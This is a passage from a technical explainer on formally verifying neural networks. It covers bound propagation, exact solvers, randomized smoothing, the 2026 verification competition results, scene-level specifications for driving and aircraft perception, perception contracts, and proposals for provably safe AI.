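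Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If s is zero or more, both units are stable and the cat score exceeds the dog score by 0.3. If s is negative, the dog score is 0 and the cat score is at least 0.1. One of the two cases must apply, so the network classifies every input in the ball as "cat".

In a larger network, the verifier splits only the cases that its bounds have not settled. With k unstable units there could be 2ᵏ cases, though there are usually far fewer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, studied five small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose trees of cases ranged in size from 163 to 2,535. At least 96.6% of the splits left the bound no worse than before, so the researchers made several splits at once before recalculating the bounds, which cut the average running time by 17% to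 30%.

### Exact solvers and collision avoidance

Another way to get a complete verifier is to write the whole network as a set of constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. An unstable unit y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, becomes four inequalities and a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

If d is 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if d is 0, they force y to be zero. The solver searches for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. If the constraints have no solution, the specification holds.

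Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. It first ignores the link between each unit's sum and its output, then repairs the units where the two don't match. It splits a unit into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so exact methods struggle with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that even networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

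Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice.

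Experts can state directly what the network should advise. One property is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own. Every condition is a range of numbers that instruments can measure, so the grounding problem does not arise.

The experts wrote ten properties, which give 186 combinations of property and network. Verifying one combination originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. The winning program took about two seconds for many of them. It proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found inputs for which the network violates it in the other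 47. The ten properties only partly specify how the networks should behave.

For image networks, the property to prove is nearly always local robustness, but there are exceptions. For example, Kouvaros and Lomuscio verified a digit classifier against changes in brightness, contrast and position.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods above trace bounds through every layer, which becomes very hard for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network f as a black box and building a new classifier, g, from its outputs. To classify an image, g adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the class that f produced most often.

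Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then answers "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. For a perturbation δ, this turns out to be one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, since the perturbation then moves the noisy copies straight towards the boundary. The share of votes for "cat" falls to

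Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation. In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes, and one of 0.64 could reduce it to exactly half. No larger radius would be valid for every classifier with the same p. The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a program that classifies 10,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is below 0.5, the program gives no answer. When 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower limit is about 0.89, so the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that p = 0.9 would give. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance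 of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten wrong ones. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 1.6.

The certificate applies to g, so getting its protection requires running the vote for every prediction, which takes far more computing than running f once. Researchers are trying to reduce this computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports tests on devices as small as a Raspberry Pi.

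In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%. These radii allow only small changes. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each value by about a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 radius would have to be about 6.1 to cover the usual L∞ ball of 4/255.

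### Training with provable bounds

Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a network trained in the ordinary way, but developers can train a network to make them tight. For each training image, the program calculates the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class, then applies the usual cross-entropy loss to these worst-case scores. The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so the program can calculate gradients through them and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

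Adversarial training uses the worst image an attack can find, so it underestimates the true worst case, while training on bounds overestimates it. Training on bounds therefore penalizes the network for the looseness of the bounds as well as for its real weaknesses, and the network usually becomes less accurate. Developers reduce this effect in several ways. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a version of bound-based training in which the radius grows from zero to 8/255 over the first half of training. Das and colleagues describe one method that calculates bounds for only a small part of the ball and another that combines bounds with attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses a network that already resists attacks to guide the training of one that is easier to verify.

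The six CNN-7 networks in the table are seven-layer convolutional networks trained with a mixture of bounds and attacks. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness. For the CNN-7 networks, the upper limit adds the images that the verifier could not settle. The last row gives the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, whose upper limit comes from attacks. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images.

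| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
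| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | None reported | 73.71% |

At 8/255, the certified networks are far behind the leader and well behind the average robust model that Bunzel surveyed. Weak verification explains almost none of this gap, because the verifier left only about 1.3% of images undecided. The networks themselves are less accurate and less robust, apparently because of the training that makes them easy to verify.

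At 2/255, the verifier is a more serious obstacle. The wide network has the higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more or less robust than the narrower network. The limit of 1,000 seconds per image was too short to determine which. Across all six networks, 2,994 images reached that limit, using almost 35 days of computing without an answer.

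Methods that limit how fast a network's scores can change have done better than the figures at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves that radius out of a comparison because these "Lipschitz-based methods" have long led there. If the gap between the top two scores is 2, and no change of size r can alter that gap by more than 10r, then no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. The proof takes almost no computing, but the limit has to hold for every input, which restricts what the network can learn.

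### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers, and 13 took part in July 2026. A verifier earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points on each of 24 benchmarks so that the best verifier got 100.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6.

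The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on four of the image benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each network | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
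| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first three benchmarks exclude images that simple linear bounds could verify, so these results are not certified accuracies. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 tasks chosen from the six CNN-7 networks.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its 18 tasks allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers in the image, and a change to one pixel probably leaves most units stable. α,β-CROWN settled 15 of the tasks in under 30 seconds each, while the other three took more than 17 minutes each. The vision transformers are tiny compared with the robust one that Wang and colleagues trained for ImageNet, which has a billion parameters. They have two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their tasks unsettled,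 even though the radius was only 1/255.

One verifier, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200 transformer tasks, in about a second each. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which attacks found adversarial examples, so the benchmark would not expose a verifier that returns "holds" too readily. ACT's result may be a real advance, but this benchmark cannot confirm it, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

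Eight of the 13 verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, produced at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample, and a last-minute bug caused 955 of these errors in one verifier. A verifier is itself a complicated program, so bugs in its code can make its proofs wrong. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output each proof in a form that another program can check.

Rounding errors cause a subtler problem because many verification methods treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, while a computer rounds the result of nearly every calculation. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, such as an image just outside the norm ball. They could therefore count two verifiers as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it.

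Under the 2026 rules, the altered image must lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers recalculate the network's output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier that found the image still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a verifier that proved the property. This makes the judging reproducible, but the standard software also rounds, so the same network could give different answers on different computers for an image extremely close to a decision boundary.

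The competition also included a more expressive specification language and networks with built-in image generators, but most of its tasks on photographs concerned local robustness. One benchmark instead covers camera movements, though only very small ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Limits of a local robustness proof

A proof of local robustness does not show that the network's original label was right, since a network can give the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball around an input. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but only because people have already labelled the test images.

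The proof also covers only the ball around one photograph. If a network has a certified accuracy of 35.49% on 10,000 test images, its certified accuracy on new images from the same source will probably be within about a percentage point of that. But proving anything about a particular new image requires running the verifier on it.

In principle, a car could get some protection by verifying every picture from its camera as it arrives. If the network's answer is the same throughout the ball around an altered picture, and the alteration was no larger than the ball's radius, then the unaltered picture is in the ball too and gets the same answer. Verification would therefore show that a small digital perturbation had not changed the network's answer, but not that the answer was right. The verifiers are also much too slow. They often needed between a second and a minute per picture for small networks,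 while a video camera typically records 30 pictures a second.

A verifier also cannot check that every image in the ball belongs to the same category. This assumption is safe at the radii of 1/255 and 2/255 used in many of these benchmarks, but it was false for the MNIST network with a valid proof at 0.4.

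## Specifications that describe scenes instead of pixels

Nobody can write down which lists of 150,528 pixel values show a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, but the scene itself is easy to describe with a few numbers for the pedestrian's position, the camera's height and the sun's angle. Several research groups have therefore written specifications about scenes and used a program to turn each scene into pixels.

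### Semantic robustness

Seshia and colleagues gave this idea a formal shape in 2018. Let s be the description of a scene, and let R be a rendering procedure that turns it into an image R(s). A network f is semantically robust if

for all s and s′, if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)),

where ≈ means "similar". Engineers have to choose what counts as similar, both for scenes and for outputs. Suppose the sun sinks by one degree. Shadows lengthen, and pixels along their edges go from bright to dark, so the new image may be far outside any small norm ball around the old one. But the two descriptions differ only slightly, in a single number, so the rule requires similar outputs.

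Like the norm-ball rule, this specification is partial. As with global robustness, a network that switches between two labels, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", must violate it for some inputs. The specification therefore works better for networks that output a quantity, such as a distance.

A scene description usually also contains the right answer. If s places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the correct output for R(s) can be read from s without looking at the image. A specification can therefore require correct answers, not just stable ones, if somebody supplies R.

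### Simulators

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed using a driving simulator, since carmakers already train and test networks on simulated pictures. The simulator g takes settings s, such as the weather and the positions of pedestrians, and produces an image. A perception network p has to recover the settings from the image, and separate software decides how to drive. The requirement for p is

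for all s, ‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ ε,

so the recovered settings must be within ε of the true ones for every scene that the simulator can produce. Engineers can leave out settings that do not matter, such as image noise. If traffic rules differ between countries, they only have to check the driving software again.

A proof of this kind would cover combinations of settings that nobody thought to test. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A test designer could easily overlook that combination.

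In the paper's demonstration, the simulator is a short script that puts one-pixel obstacles into a small black-and-white picture, and the network must raise an alarm if an obstacle is in the bottom half. One can state that rule directly over pixels, so the example doesn't need a simulator. The paper gives no verification results, and it leaves open how to write a realistic simulator, which may have millions of settings, in a form that a solver can use.

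### Learned image generators

A neural network can replace the simulator, and verifiers can already handle neural networks. Engineers train an image generator to draw a picture from a scene description, then connect its output to the network they want to check. The two networks form one larger network whose inputs are a few scene settings instead of thousands of pixel values.

Serrano and colleagues did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulated pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, each labelled with the car's distance and angle relative to the marking. They divided the possible scenes into 400 cells, each covering just over ten centimetres of distance and less than a degree of angle. For 218 cells (55%), a solver proved that the estimate was within 25 centimetres of the truth for every scene in the cell. It found a counterexample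 in 56 cells and couldn't decide the other 126. The whole run took almost nine days.

Each counterexample was a distance and an angle, so it showed where the car would misjudge its position. Serrano and colleagues call the proofs correct "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that the proofs cover only images the generator produces.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved how a small aircraft steered by a neural network would behave over time. The aircraft moves along a runway at 5 metres per second, and a camera on its wing takes pictures, shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these into a steering angle. A generative model produces such pictures from the aircraft's true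 position and heading, plus two numbers for anything else that changes the picture, such as whether a painted dash is in view.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles that the network could output for any picture from the generator. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this, they proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves the runway. If the error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

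All the training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. To check how well the generator covered them, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the closest picture the generator could produce to each one. One version of the generator apparently produced only the stretches between the painted dashes. A proof based on that version could have been valid without covering any picture that contained a dash. The version they used was much better, and in its worst match the angle of the runway's edge was slightly off.

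Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the method to larger networks, including one that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, 3,463 led to crashes in simulation, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained undecided. Much of the uncertainty came from dividing the scenes into cells. A slow car moves less than one cell in a twentieth of a second, but the method has to include every cell the car might touch. An almost stationary car can therefore appear to creep forward, cell by cell, until it crashes. When the network controlled the brakes only five times a second, braking got slightly worse but the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%.

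Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. In their braking example, the image generator uses four numbers to set the scene's appearance, and the proofs let each vary only from −0.01 to 0.01. So the proofs probably cover very little variation in how the road and the other vehicle look.

A generator can also describe a change to a photograph instead of a whole scene. Robey's thesis on robust deep learning covers networks that learn from examples how pictures change in, say, snow or poor light. If G(x, z) is the photograph x after a change of strength z, the specification is

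for all z in a chosen range, f(G(x, z)) = y.

In 2022 Haoze Wu, Robey and colleagues verified properties of this kind for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These properties can cover realistic changes far outside any norm ball, but the proofs still start from images that people have labelled and cover only the changes that G has learned.

### Specification networks

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a second network into the formula itself. Suppose that f controls a car and must brake for stop signs. They propose training another network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and requiring that

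for all images x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Here g is a specification network. The solver combines f and g into one set of constraints and searches for an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f does not trigger braking.

If the solver proves the formula, f can fail to brake for a real stop sign only if g also misses that sign, so the car's miss rate is no higher than g's. However, f must also brake for everything that g mistakes for a stop sign, and a car that always brakes satisfies the formula.

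Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that f gives an image the label c whenever g recognises class c in it. They used small networks for MNIST digits and for ten kinds of German traffic sign. For traffic signs, the solver proved the property for every pair of networks. For digits, it found a counterexample for every pair except one, on which it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that shrinking the traffic-sign pictures to 16 by 16 pixels allowed the proofs to succeed. The property would also hold if g never recognised class c in any image, so engineers should rule that out before relying on such a proof.

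The formula covers every possible list of pixels, so a counterexample can be meaningless noise. When checking another property, about a classifier's confidence, Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures like those in its training set. They searched only among inputs that it could reconstruct closely. The counterexamples they show from this search look like digits, while an unrestricted search often produced noise.

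Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had tried a similar idea on an Audi network that outputs the next point for a car to steer towards. They trained a small classifier to recognise roads that bend strongly to the right. Its input was the signals in one of the steering network's last layers, so the verifier only had to analyse the few layers after that. Under certain assumptions, they proved that the steering network never outputs a point far to the left on such roads, but they couldn't prove that it never outputs one straight ahead.

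The guarantee assumes that the internal signals stay within the range observed on training pictures from a stretch of German motorway. The car can check this as it drives and warn if a signal leaves the range. The guarantee also assumes that the small classifier makes no mistakes. If the classifier misses a right-hand bend in a share γ of all pictures, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. The classifier also depends on the early layers of the network it helps to check, so both can fail together if those layers lose the information about the bend.

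### Requirements for the whole car

If a network calls a pedestrian a lamp post and the car stops anyway, nobody is hurt. Seshia and colleagues therefore suggest specifying the whole system. For an emergency brake, the requirement is

always: if the car is moving, then distance(car, object) > Δ,

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. This system-level specification applies whatever the network calls the object, and instruments can measure everything in it. But it does not directly determine what the network has to output. From requirements like this one, Seshia and colleagues had been able to work out where to search for the network's errors, but not a specification for the network.

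Perception contracts, which Angello Astorga and colleagues described in 2023, provide that link. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains, a contract M assigns a set of permitted network outputs, M(x), to each true state x, such as a true distance. In the chosen environments, the network's output must always be in M(x), and the controller must keep the system safe whichever output in M(x) it receives.

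Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance 20 times a second. As soon as an estimate is 35 metres or less, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops. It must stop at least 2 metres from the obstacle.

The braking distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so braking must begin at least 27 metres away. The car travels 1 metre between estimates, so it always gets one while the true distance is between 27 and 28 metres. If the network never overestimates by more than 7 metres, that estimate will be 35 metres or less, and the car will brake in time. With d for the true distance, the contract is therefore

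M(d) = all estimates from 0 to d + 7.

The permitted error shrinks as the speed rises and reaches zero at about 22.6 metres per second (81 km/h). Above that speed, even a perfect network couldn't keep the car safe with this braking rule. The contract is also partial, because a network that always outputs 0 satisfies it even though the car would never get anywhere. Engineers would therefore want to limit underestimates too.

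Simple arithmetic proves that the car is safe if the network satisfies the contract. Whether it does still depends on how it handles images, but engineers can test this against laser rangefinder measurements instead of human labels. In practice, they often build contracts from data, so the evidence that the network satisfies them is usually statistical.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies contracts to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The method adjusts the contract to the data and the safety requirement, and identifies conditions in which the vehicle is safe. It can also find conditions that might make the vehicle unsafe, such as a low sun.

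While the vehicle is moving, a controller can use a contract in reverse, working back from an observation to the states that could have produced it. In the braking example, an estimate of 33 metres means the obstacle could be as close as 26 metres, so a cautious controller would plan for 26. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes a method of this kind. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trains a model to give an error bound for each estimate, which the controller can allow for.

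### Requirements in ordinary language

Vision-language models let engineers state requirements in words. In 2024 Ravi Mangal, Nina Narodytska and colleagues proposed a specification language built from concepts that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, can score. A requirement might be that whenever a classifier labels a picture "truck", the picture must match "metallic" better than "ears". They linked the classifier's internal signals to CLIP's so that a verifier could check such requirements.

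A proof of this kind depends on CLIP scoring the concepts as people would, which it failed to do for the noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues found.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, use language models for testing instead of proof. One of their requirements is that the car does not accelerate when another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. Their program, SeFaR, starts with pictures for which the network meets the requirement. It then uses an image editor to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, and runs the network again. A vision-language model describes how the pictures that cause failures differ from the originals, and SeFaR groups these descriptions to find likely causes.

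Making the vehicle in front green led to a wrong decision in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue vehicles, 10.5% for trucks and 25.5% for green trucks. In pictures from Mars rovers, adding a dust storm made a network miss big rocks in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures.

On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed an error, and 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement. Both averages are rough. The 16.3% leaves out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round of edits caused no failures, so the average over all the combinations tried would be lower. The 93.4% relies on other networks that checked whether the condition still held, and the ones used for driving pictures are right only about 95% of the time. After looking at some of the rejected pictures, Mozumder and colleagues concluded that these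 networks had been too strict.

One requirement is that the car accelerates when its lane has a green light and no vehicle is close in front. In some of the original pictures for this requirement, the light is not clearly visible. A person could not tell from such a picture whether to accelerate, so it is hard to count it as an error when the network does not accelerate.

### Languages for writing specifications

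Until recently, the standard format for verifiers, VNN-LIB, could not express most of these specifications. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 had no way to state a property that involved several networks or used one network more than once. Researchers sometimes worked around the format's limits by building part of the specification into the network. A benchmark based on the taxiing aircraft required comparing the output with a formula that used the input, so they added connections that carried the input values straight to the output.

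VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and multiple networks. An engineer can now write the stop-sign formula with f and g as separate networks, or apply the same network to two scenes, which semantic robustness requires. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 verification competition had a version in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them.

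CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research organisation CEA, offers similar freedom. Michele Alberti, Girard-Satabin and colleagues described it in 2025. An engineer writes one specification, which can involve several neural networks or other learned models such as decision trees. CAISAR translates it into queries that existing verifiers accept, editing the networks themselves where necessary.

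In either language, an engineer can name a network "stop_sign" and use it in a formula, but the name does not make the network better at recognising stop signs.

### The regress objection

The methods that use a simulator, generator or specification network all substitute it for a definition of "pedestrian" or "stop sign", but nobody has a specification for the substitute either. This moves the gap between the formula and the real category into a different program. For example, if a simulator contains no wheelchair users, a proof about every scene it can produce does not cover them.

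Engineers can partly measure that gap. If every real picture is within distance ρ of a generated picture of the same scene, and a verifier proves the network correct on every picture within ρ of each generated picture, then the network is correct on every real picture. In practice, engineers can check the first condition only on a sample of real pictures, so they get only a limit on the average error rate. They would get the same limit by running the network on that sample and finding no errors.

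Checking the generator does not involve the network, so engineers can reuse the check for later versions of the network. A verifier can also track a vehicle through situations that are rare in test data, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft near the edge of the runway. A proof for a slightly larger ball would also cover attacks that alter the real pictures.

Xie and colleagues recommend training a specification network on different data from the network it checks, and preferably with a different design, to avoid systematic errors. This helps engineers find mistakes, because at least one network is wrong whenever the two disagree about a clear picture of a stop sign. It does not rule out shared mistakes. The stop-sign formula holds only if g misses every sign that f misses, so a proof can succeed only if f misses no signs or g misses all the same ones. Shared misses are plausible because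 adversarial images made for one network often fool others with different designs.

In a 2026 competition benchmark from Cai, Bak and a colleague, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the two distances are close. The two networks were trained together, so they could easily share errors. If the generator draws vehicles too small, the second network may have learned to match those undersized vehicles to the requested distances, and the proof could still succeed.

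A better reply is that some stand-ins are easier to inspect than a classifier. In a simulator, a pedestrian's position is a number in the program, and an engineer can look through the available pedestrian figures and notice that none uses a wheelchair. A learned generator is harder to inspect. People can look at its pictures, and the test by Katz and colleagues exposed the missing dashes, but nobody can list everything it will never draw. However, realistic simulators are also the hardest to verify, and *CAMUS* did not attempt one.

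Engineers can also limit where the system operates. There are far fewer cases to overlook on a single runway in clear daylight than on a city street. The system then has to detect when it has left those conditions, using a monitor such as the one Cheng and colleagues used. A monitor that checks internal signals will miss any unfamiliar scene that produces ordinary-looking signals.

The objection is least damaging when the stand-in concerns something instruments can measure, such as distance, because a contract about distance doesn't have to define a pedestrian. A specification network for stop signs, however, is a second classifier, and engineers can find its errors only by testing.

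### Provably safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia and Szegedy, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. It combines a world model, which predicts how the AI system's actions would affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model. For the taxiing aircraft, the image generator and the equations of motion make up the world model, and the specification is to stay on the runway.

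In a critique published the same year, Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs are about models, not the world. For the most serious threats, he thinks nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough. This is the regress objection on a much larger scale, because the model may have to cover human bodies and societies instead of one runway.

The proposal faces that objection, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as the world model behind it. They rank possible world models by how much confidence each justifies, and put models proved to follow from the basic laws of physics at the top. But a better world model would not settle what the specification should mean. "Harm" is at least as hard to define as "pedestrian", and no instrument measures it. The warning about networks that score proposed actions also applies here, because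 a powerful search may find plans that the world model wrongly rates as safe.

How serious this problem is depends on what people want to prove. A proof that an AI-written program never reads another user's files needs an accurate model of the computer, but not a definition of harm or a way to recognise a person.
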